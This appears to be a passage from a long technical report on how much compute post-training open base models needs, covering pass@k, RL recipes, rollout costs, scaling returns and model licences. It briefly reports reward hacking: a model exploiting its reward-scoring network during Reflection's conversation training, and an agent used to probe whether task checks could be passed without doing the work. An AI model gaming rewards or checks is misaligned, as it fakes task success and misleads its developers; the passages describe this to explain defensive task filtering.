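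The framework measures whether the model can already reach complete solutions and whether it has the separate skills. Qu concedes that the experiment doesn't show that the second measure improves on predictions from the first. Models that had seen G only inside combined problems even failed when tested on G alone, though they sometimes used it correctly in a full solution.

*The Coverage Principle* (Fan Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for the first measure. Coverage is the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. The paper proves that adequate coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as picking the best of N attempts to work. It also shows that next-token training tends to improve coverage, which helps explain why pretraining prepares a model for later stages.

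Coverage can differ between models with the same average loss. For example, one base might give the correct solution a probability close to 1 on half of all problems and one in a trillion on the rest, while a second gives it one in a million on every problem. Both have the same average loss on the correct solutions, because one in a million is the geometric mean of 1 and one in a trillion. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, the first base solves half the problems and the second solves almost none. Reinforcement learning could improve the first but would get almost no reward from the second.

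A developer choosing between bases should therefore measure pass@k on its own tasks. Qu cites work by Feiyang Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuned models with higher scores sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning, and pass@k at large k predicted the final results much better. Measuring pass@k takes little compute compared with training. Sixty-four attempts at each of 1,000 tasks is 64,000 rollouts, about 1% of the number DeepSeek generated for R1-Zero. The results also show which tasks the model solves sometimes but not reliably, and those are the ones to train on.

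### Which choices change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact places in an answer where reinforcement learning makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

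The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain, which suggests that part of the improvement came from choosing a better style of answer. The later choices mattered more and were harder to imitate. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", but when the researchers used fixed rules to insert it, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when to stop and check, and which other words to change.

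| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

In a second, larger set of attempts, the base caught up with the trained model, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, but here it took 256 attempts. At that point the hybrid led the trained model by 0.8 to 11 points (95% interval). Its lead over the base is less certain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' result suggests that a model can keep most of the improved judgement without losing so much variety, though they do not claim that reinforcement learning created new solutions. The hybrid runs two models at every step, so it is a research tool and not a practical product.

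### Why Qwen and Llama respond differently

Most early replications of R1 used Qwen models, and the same recipe often worked poorly on Llama. The arithmetic-puzzle experiment with the two families suggested that this was partly because Llama lacked habits such as checking and backtracking. In *OctoThinker* (2025), Zengzhi Wang and colleagues compared how the two families changed during reinforcement learning. A small Qwen2.5 base gradually wrote longer and better answers. A Llama 3.2 base of similar size improved little, and soon filled its answers with repetition until it hit the length limit.

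Continued pretraining repaired this. Llama first trained on 200 billion tokens, with a large share of high-quality mathematics text, and then on 20 billion more that included written-out reasoning. After the same reinforcement learning, the models came close to Qwen2.5 models of the same size. For a model with 3.2 billion parameters, training on 220 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or roughly $7,000 at DeepSeek's efficiency and GPU rental price. Meta used up to 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2, so the repair took about 2% as many. On a base with 37 billion active parameters, the same number of tokens would cost about $80,000.

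Llama models sometimes respond well to post-training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the same recipe on three models, and pass@1 on MATH-500 rose by 13.3 points for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and by 13.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. However, the Llama model started at 46%, close to the 48% that Meta reports on MATH for its instruction-tuned version, so it may already have had the kind of training that a raw Llama base lacks.

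Qwen's strong response is also hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried no useful information. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Most of the apparent benefit therefore did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Llama and Olmo models usually gained little or nothing from the uninformative rewards.

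Random rewards favour no answer on average, but GRPO's clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, so training on these rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often works through mathematics problems by writing Python code without running it, and does well when it does so. During training, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

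Contamination may also raise Qwen's scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen completed none of the questions from a benchmark released after the model. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement on them.

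Reinforcement learning with accurate rewards works on Qwen, but a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a particular method caused the gain. TinyZero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO all used Qwen2.5 bases. This is less of a problem for TinyZero's arithmetic puzzles, because a program can generate any number of new ones. For the AIME results, a run with random rewards on the same base would show how much of the gain came from accurate rewards. A developer that applies a Qwen recipe to another base may first need to continue pretraining that base.

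### Facts, skills and long tasks

The case that the base model sets a ceiling on what post-training can achieve is strongest where pretraining has covered a field heavily and the base can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, as on standard mathematics and programming benchmarks. New abilities are more plausible when the base has the parts of a skill and the training tasks are slightly too hard for it, but a few rollouts still succeed. If no rollout succeeds, the developer needs easier tasks, worked examples or continued pretraining first.

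Post-training improves factual knowledge least, since reinforcement learning can at best make a model more likely to produce facts it has partly learned. R1 scored only 5 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA, compared with 41 points higher on AIME. Post-training may also make made-up answers more common, though Hu and colleagues report conflicting studies. In one, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced made-up answers, while either stage alone increased them. In another, reinforcement learning often increased them even after fine-tuning. A developer working in law or medicine should therefore choose a base model with good knowledge of the field, train it on more text or let it look things up.

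How much skill post-training can add depends more on the borrower's work. The same base can fail completely or learn quickly depending on a few hundred examples, as in Qu's experiment. Designing tasks of the right difficulty takes expertise and experiments, but it may achieve more than a longer training run on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

Long tasks blur the distinction between reliability and new ability. Suppose a software task takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time and can't correct mistakes. It completes the task in about one of 38,000 attempts, so even its pass@256 is only 0.7%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. The model could already do every step, but by any practical test it has gained the ability to do the task. Real agents can often notice and undo mistakes, so the numbers would differ,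 but small improvements in each step should still add up over a long task. This may be why coding agents such as Composer have more to gain from reinforcement learning than tests on competition problems suggest.

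## The compute that post-training still needs

Reinforcement learning may add most to a base model on long tasks, but these tasks also take the most compute to train on. A coding agent can work for an hour on one attempt, and the developer needs many attempts at each task. A developer that downloads a base model still has to supply all of this compute. When DeepSeek trained R1, reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pretraining. By late 2026, at least one developer was using about twice as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

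### The cost of a rollout

A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it processes while producing a rollout. Training on that token takes about 6N more, as in pretraining. The compute for reinforcement learning is therefore

$$C \approx 2N\,T_{\text{rollout}} + 6N\,T_{\text{train}}$$

where the first T is the number of tokens the model processes while producing rollouts, and the second is the number of tokens in the rollouts that the developer trains on. If the developer trains on every rollout once, the two are equal and each token costs 8N, a third more than in pretraining. If half the groups are useless because every attempt passed or every attempt failed, the cost for each token of training rises to 10N.

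Some recipes need more compute. A penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model adds another 2N per token, because the reference copy has to process the rollout too. Long rollouts can also fill the chips' memory during training. The program then discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which adds roughly another 2N. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method for Beam, an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters that the American start-up trained from scratch.

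The token counts include text that the model reads, such as source files and command output, and this text can make up most of the total. In much of Beam's training, the model processed more tokens of new input than it generated, even though the system reused earlier calculations for over 94% of the input.

Suppose a developer trains Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, as a coding agent on 100,000 tasks with 16 rollouts each. If the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 50,000 in each rollout, the 1.6 million rollouts contain 240 billion tokens.

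| Part of the run | Operations per token | Total operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the rollouts | 2 × 32 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 288,000 |
| Training on them | 6 × 32 billion | 4.6 × 10²² | 64,000 |
| Total | 8 × 32 billion | 6.1 × 10²² | 352,000 |

The chip-hour estimate assumes that each chip trains at 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a fifth of an Nvidia H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that producing the rollouts takes 4.5 times as many chip-hours as training on them, close to the ratio in Beam's run. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is about $700,000. A developer with 256 chips would need 57 days.

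The run takes about 1% as many operations as Moonshot used to pretrain K2 and K2.5, but about 7% as many chip-hours as that pretraining would take at DeepSeek's speed. Similarly, if R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its run took 0.5% as many operations as training V3's base but 3.6% as many chip-hours. An estimate in FLOPs therefore makes reinforcement learning look as if it needs much less chip time than it does.

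### Why generation wastes chip time

To write one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from its memory. A dense model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so fetching the parameters takes 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and they can't start on the next token because it depends on this one. In training, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the parameters.

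The usual remedy is to generate many rollouts together, so that one fetch of the parameters serves all of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each rollout, and these grow with its length, so fewer rollouts fit when they are long. A mixture of experts makes this harder still, because different tokens go to different experts, and a large batch needs nearly all of the model's parameters even though each token uses only a small fraction of them.

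At its largest, Beam's reinforcement learning run used 8,576 chips to generate rollouts and 1,920 to train on them. During the run, Reflection AI raised the number of generating chips per training chip from 3.9 to 5.4. Generating a rollout takes a third as many operations as training on it, so each training chip did roughly 12 to 16 times as many useful operations as each generating chip. The true difference was somewhat smaller, because the generating chips also worked on rollouts that were later discarded.

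Rollouts also take very different amounts of time. The median rollout in Beam's run finished in about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken over six hours. If the trainer had waited for the slowest rollout each time, thousands of chips would have sat idle.

Reflection therefore let generation and training run at the same time. When the trainer updates the weights, the generating chips load them and continue their unfinished rollouts, so different parts of one rollout can come from different versions of the model. On average, the weights that generated a token were five versions old by the time the trainer used it. This overlap keeps the chips busy but can make training less stable. It also adds work, because the model has to reprocess the earlier part of each unfinished rollout after every update. A borrower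 that wants to train on long tasks needs either engineers who can build a system like this or a system it can rent.

A limit on a chip's arithmetic speed constrains pretraining more than it constrains generation, which depends more on how fast the chip reads memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export limits. It has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but reads memory slightly faster, at 4 terabytes per second.

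### Tasks, failed experiments and customers

The developer also needs tasks to train on, and each task needs a check that rewards right answers. Reflection AI collected several million tasks from public sources, vendors and its own software, then kept nearly one million. It found that public tasks needed heavy filtering before they were useful for a strong model. Vendors' tasks were good but expensive.

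Much of the work was finding faulty tasks. For a command-line task, Reflection required the reference solution to pass in all five runs and a script that did nothing to fail in all five. A strong model then had to solve the task, and another agent tried to pass the check without doing the work. Reflection discarded every task where this agent succeeded.

Science questions had subtler faults. If the reference answer was 3.5 metres per second, the grader might accept or reject an answer of 3.51 metres per second or 351 centimetres per second. Correct reasoning would then earn a reward on some attempts and a penalty on others. Reflection rewrote such questions to state the units, precision and physical constants.

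Tasks also become less useful as the model learns to solve them. Beam reliably solved about 10% of the competitive-programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. A developer that wants to continue training needs harder tasks, which usually cost more to make and check.

Coding tasks need ordinary computers to run the model's commands, as well as AI chips. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam's training and grading used roughly 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run code without affecting other systems), or about 13 for each of roughly 100 million rollouts. Reflection ran them on more than 20 clusters in four regions.

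Some training runs also fail. In Reflection's training for conversation, the first recipe improved the model at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the network that scored its answers. The second stopped improving early, and only a later recipe kept working. Beam's production runs for coding and reasoning generated over 80 million rollouts, and the wider campaign, including preliminary tests and final distillation, generated over 100 million. Roughly a fifth of the rollouts therefore came from outside the production runs, not counting the chip time spent filtering tasks. Denain and Wu's finding that final runs take a minority of R&D compute probably applies to borrowers too, since a free base removes only one of the final runs.

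A developer that succeeds must then serve the model to customers. Suppose 100,000 programmers each use the agent in the example for a million tokens a day. If the chips work as efficiently as they did in producing rollouts, serving these programmers takes about 5,000 chips running day and night. Those chips would use as much chip time in three days as the whole training run did. Real systems can need far less by reusing earlier calculations and compressing the model.

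Compressing a model takes much less compute than training it. Beam takes up 934 gibibytes at 16-bit precision and needs eight Nvidia B300 chips for its full context of a million tokens. Reflection made a 4-bit version by compressing the expert layers, which took about six hours on eight chips. The compressed model fits on four chips. When serving each user at 50 tokens per second, it produced six times as much output per chip as the full version. By the company's own measurements, it kept about 99% of the original's benchmark performance. Even so, serving a popular product occupies chips that the developer could otherwise use to train its next model.

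### From a twentieth of pretraining to twice as much

In early 2025, the reasoning stage used little compute. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs for R1 and about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The R1 estimate is nearly a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3, and it was probably too high. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours for the R1 models, which would be only 1.8 × 10²³ FLOPs even at the speed of V3's pretraining, and reinforcement learning performs fewer FLOPs per chip-hour.

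The ratio has since risen a great deal:

| Model | Release | Further training relative to pretraining | Pretraining's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | about 3 | about 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 5.7 | 15% |
| Beam | October 2026 | about 2.2 | about 31% |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing. The figures for R1 and Beam are chip-hours, while the figure for Grok 4 comes from a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch. Cursor has not said what its percentages for the Composer models measure, and they include continued pretraining. But these differences in method are too small to explain a rise from 0.05 to more than 2.

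Beam is the best documented of the recent models. Reflection AI pretrained it on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. The reinforcement learning used about 10,500 of the same chips for about four weeks, or up to 7.1 million chip-hours. The total may be lower because the number of chips changed during the run. Including Beam's continued pretraining would slightly lower the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute.

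The ratio would also be higher if the pretraining had been more efficient. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which works out to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per chip. DeepSeek got more from each H800, a much slower chip.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining also took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so anyone could download a base pretrained with as much compute as Beam's almost two years before Beam came out. A developer that started from a free base and repeated Reflection's reinforcement learning would save about 31% of the total chip time for pretraining and reinforcement learning. One that repeated DeepSeek's work on R1 from V3's weights would save 95%. The pretraining subsidy is the same size in both cases, but it covers only about a third as large a share of the total chip time in Reflection's case.

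At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, Beam's two runs would cost about $41 million, including $28 million for the reinforcement learning. Reflection pays SpaceX's AI company $150 million a month from July 2026 for GB300 chips and other hardware in the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). From July to September that comes to $450 million, about 11 times the estimated cost of the two runs. The lease also covers experiments, later models and spare capacity, and some of Beam's training may have taken place elsewhere. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice.

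### Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying

If each improvement takes much more compute than the last, developers with few chips will fall behind as the leaders scale up. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning does have poor returns on added compute.

His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, both showing accuracy on AIME as compute increases about a hundredfold. When OpenAI increased the compute o1 used to answer each question, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. When it increased the compute for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep. If that trend continued, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute, compared with 100 times as much compute per answer. OpenAI's later graph for o3 was roughly consistent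 with this: accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord also argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Training happens once, but longer reasoning takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, so the total grows with the number of users.

The early gains from scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to require little extra compute because that stage started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer that starts from an open base model doesn't do the pretraining itself, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies its own training compute by nearly ten from the start. Many companies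 can still afford that at R1's scale, but not at Beam's.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

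This helps a developer that wants to offer last year's abilities more than one trying to match the current frontier, because the price of the newest abilities hasn't fallen yet. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small distilled models tend to do better on them than in other work.

Epoch also objects that the evidence for poor returns is thin. OpenAI's graph had only a few points and no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to train efficiently while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its costs. Epoch cites experiments in which an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as ordinary GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute.

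The most thorough measurements come from Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare recipes, and called the best one ScaleRL. They found that accuracy on held-out mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the accuracy before training, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half of its possible gain when the compute C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 1, the model makes 90% of the gain at nine times C_mid and 99% at 99 times C_mid. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, so the curve can fit OpenAI's graphs and still level off at higher compute.

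Different recipes had different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and Reflection did the same for Beam. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. For ScaleRL, the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run was enough to predict the second half well.

These results let a borrower with few chips compare recipes in short runs and stop the ones whose performance would level off too low. They also suggest that the choice of base matters more than a longer run. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But the study's 400,000 chip-hours were nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for the R1 models, so few borrowers could have done this research themselves. The main tests covered mathematics,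 and nobody knows whether the same curves describe long software tasks.

Beam provides some evidence on such tasks. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, its success rate rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run. Reflection AI says that scores showed no sign of levelling off, but it also introduced harder software tasks during that period, so more compute may not be the only cause of the rise. Beam did better after reinforcement learning even at the same answer length, so the gain did not come only from longer reasoning. But training also made long reasoning more useful, as Ord's argument predicts.

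Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning produced "long, log-linear performance improvement" in MAI-Thinking-1, a model with 35 billion active parameters. Each equal gain in performance therefore takes the same multiple of compute, as in the middle of the S-shaped curve. Developers with many chips can keep multiplying their compute for longer than others can.

### Whether cheap training makes up for fewer chips

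Models trained cheaply, such as R1 and s1, led many people to conclude that limits on chips no longer matter much. Thomson Reuters, the information company, makes a version of this case in a technical report on its model, arguing that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models. Its method goes beyond light fine-tuning to include both continued pretraining and post-training, with safeguards against forgetting.

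Epoch AI is sceptical that developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute can keep up. Such a developer could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' outputs. Epoch mainly argues that each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

Developers short of compute are probably still at a disadvantage in inventing new methods, because testing them takes compute and some methods save more compute at larger scales. The leading companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

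Developers can copy a new method quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. The leaders can also copy from smaller developers, especially those that publish their work.

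Training on a stronger model's outputs favours the smaller developer. Epoch tentatively estimates that it makes compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities, and much further on some narrow ones. It also takes little data, as about 4 billion tokens may be enough to distil R1. But Epoch doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it does not rule it out. A student much smaller than its teacher loses ability, and leading companies can withhold their best models from the public.

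Epoch doesn't count downloading a base model as a separate saving in its argument, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the smaller developer has 10, and each would use an eighth for pretraining. That would leave the leader 87.5 units for everything else and the smaller developer 8.75, a tenfold gap. If the smaller developer starts from a free base model instead, it can use all 10 units for everything else, and the gap narrows to 8.75 times. The free base may also be much better than anything the smaller developer could have pretrained with 1.25 units, an important benefit that this calculation leaves out.

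A few chip-hours were enough for s1 to do well in competition mathematics, so a shortage of chips need not stop a developer with a narrow aim. But nobody has matched the current frontier across a broad range of work with so little compute. Composer 2.5 took far more and came close only in coding.

More compute does not guarantee a better model either. Beam had one of the largest documented reinforcement-learning runs on an open model, but that was not enough to match the best open models, let alone the closed ones. Help Net Security reports that Beam scored 44.4 on DeepSWE, compared with 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has fewer active parameters. DeepSeek's total compute for that model is unknown, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek used compute more efficiently.

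Limits on chips therefore still constrain borrowers, but in different ways. A borrower skips pretraining, so it doesn't need one very large cluster. It can spread rollout generation over several sites and use chips that are slow at arithmetic. It still needs many chips, since rollouts, experiments and serving customers all compete for them. Export controls that target the fastest chips or the largest clusters would probably affect a borrower less than controls on the total hardware it can buy or rent.

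### Cursor moves to training from scratch

Cursor had more money than most start-ups, but in April 2026, a month after releasing Composer 2, it said compute was the bottleneck on its training. It then turned to training a larger model from scratch in SpaceX's data centres, with 10 to 20 times the compute, and later became part of SpaceX.

The way compute was divided in Composer 2.5 helps to explain this decision. If Cursor had pretrained a similar base, that would have added only about 18% to its compute, not counting the experiments needed to develop the base. In return, Cursor could have chosen the model's size and training text, and avoided the political risk of building on a Chinese model. Even with the extra compute for experiments, the subsidy had become small enough for Cursor to give up.

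Comparing Composer 2.5 with Grok 4.5, a later model from SpaceX's AI company, would not measure the value of the move, because the models differ in their bases, post-training and amounts of compute. A higher score for Grok 4.5 would not show how much of the difference came from pretraining. Measuring that would require giving Kimi K2.5 and a newly pretrained base the same reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and with the same number of chips.

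## Which base models are available and how far they trail the frontier

Cursor had the money to stop building on other companies' models, but most developers short of compute don't. What they can build depends on which weights those companies publish, in what form and how soon. By December 2026 they could choose among several very large open models, the best of which trailed closed models by about four months on average. But only some of the open models came with a true base checkpoint, and several of the newest had conditions on commercial use.

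### What makes a release a good starting point

How useful a release is to a developer short of compute depends on its capability, whether it includes a true base checkpoint, its licence, and the hardware needed to train it further.

Factual knowledge matters when choosing a base model because post-training adds little of it. DeepSeek reports that the base checkpoint of V4 Pro scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, while that of V4 Flash scored 30.1%. After DeepSeek's post-training, Pro and Flash scored almost the same on a mathematics competition (95.2% and 94.8%), but Pro still led on SimpleQA Verified by 57.9% to 34.1%. A developer building a mathematics tutor could therefore start from Flash, which has about a quarter of Pro's active parameters. Flash would probably be a poor choice for a legal research tool, which relies more on factual knowledge.

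A developer who starts from a base checkpoint can choose all the post-training. The collection page *Kimi-K2* (2025) includes a base checkpoint that Moonshot published for Kimi K2, but the download page *Kimi K3* mentions none for the newer model. K3's released weights have already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the model always reasons before it answers. A developer who wants quick answers would have to train the model to skip the reasoning. Moonshot's reinforcement learning may also have narrowed the range of solutions K3 can reach.

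Still, a developer with very few chips may prefer the post-trained version, because the publisher may have used more compute for post-training than for the base model, as was the case with Beam. The lack of a base checkpoint matters more to developers who plan a lot of continued pretraining, because it can damage the skills that post-training added.

The hardware needed for further training depends on the total number of parameters, not the active ones. In a common set-up, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which to change it), and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. The memory needed is then

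$$M \approx 16\,N_{\text{total}}\ \text{bytes}$$

Training all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes about 45 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a developer needs 318 of them before loading any text. Running a model takes far fewer chips. The hardware guide *GLM-5.3* lists 16 H200s as the minimum for running that model at 16-bit precision, whereas training all of its weights would take at least 86.

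Developers can avoid much of this by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added weights, a method called LoRA. John Schulman and colleagues at the American company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA matched full training for reinforcement learning but fell behind on large datasets. It is therefore a better substitute for full training in reinforcement learning than in continued pretraining, which typically uses large datasets.

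### The strongest open releases

The table covers large open models as of December 2026. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. The last column gives the number of H200s needed to hold everything for full training, calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Weights out | Base checkpoint | Licence | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | July 2026 | None mentioned | Kimi K3 License | 318 |
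| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | November 2026 | – | Moonshot's own | 318 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | April 2026 | Yes | MIT | 182 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion | April 2026 | Yes | MIT | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion, about 40 billion | August 2026 | None listed | Z.ai's own, close to MIT | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | – | Yes | – | – | – |
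| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion, 41 billion | December 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | 77 |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 501 billion, 23 billion | October 2026 | – | Apache 2.0 | 57 |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion, 66 billion | Not yet | – | – | 311 |

The rows for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are based on the developers' own pages. Mistral AI gives its model's size and licence, and the European Open Source AI Index lists the base checkpoint. The GLM-5.3 row is based mainly on noze's *GLM-5.3*, which calls the main model "the base" although it is fully post-trained. The active parameter count for GLM-5.3 is the Reuters figure for GLM-5.2, because the two models share a base model according to Interfaze's *GLM 5.3*.

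DeepSeek V4 Pro is the strongest confirmed base checkpoint in the table. DeepSeek pretrained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, using nearly three times as much compute as for V3. In August the company replaced the April preview with the finished model and kept the MIT licence, as NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* notes. Mistral Large 3 is a year old, but it is a large European base model with few legal conditions.

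MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Nobody else can train M4 until the weights are out. The company designed M4 for chips with little fast memory. A new attention mechanism cuts the stored intermediate results to a quarter, and most of what remains moves to ordinary solid-state drives. In MiniMax's tests, generation was eight times as fast with the new mechanism as with the previous version. That could make rollouts much cheaper for a borrower, since memory is usually what limits them.

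### Conditions on commercial use

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let a company modify a model and sell the result with few obligations beyond keeping the legal notices. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has a modified MIT licence with one extra condition. If a product uses the model or anything derived from it and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface.

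Further training does not remove that duty, because a post-trained model is a derivative. In November 2025, Cursor announced over $1 billion in annualised revenue, or more than $80 million a month, so the public licence would have required it to name Kimi. The authorised commercial partnership behind Composer 2 may have replaced those terms.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar display rule. A company that offers the model to others as a service and makes more than $20 million a year must also sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. MiniMax's licence for M3, the predecessor of M4, is stricter. It requires notice and attribution for commercial use, and prior authorisation for products with more than $20 million in annual revenue, systems-analysis.ru reports. A start-up earning $2 million a month would need MiniMax's permission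 but would have only a tenth of the revenue that triggers Kimi's display rule.

GLM-5.3's extra license clause affects only very large companies. A business that sells access to the model, or lets customers fine-tune it, must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion a year. The clause exempts products in which the model powers specific features, so a coding tool like Cursor would be exempt at any size. A company that falls under the clause could instead start from GLM-5.2, which SemiAnalysis describes as having a plain MIT license, and repeat the later post-training itself.

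In 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues observed that licences for Chinese models were becoming more permissive. DeepSeek moved from a restricted licence for V3 to MIT for R1, and Alibaba moved from research-only terms for some Qwen2.5 models to Apache 2.0 for Qwen3. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, however, have since added conditions to the licences for their newest large models. Most of these conditions place no burden on a small developer, but a developer may have to negotiate with its supplier once its product becomes valuable.

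### Four months on average

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (39 in late 2025, by Meinhardt and colleagues' count) into one score. Epoch measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score, then averages these intervals over many scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

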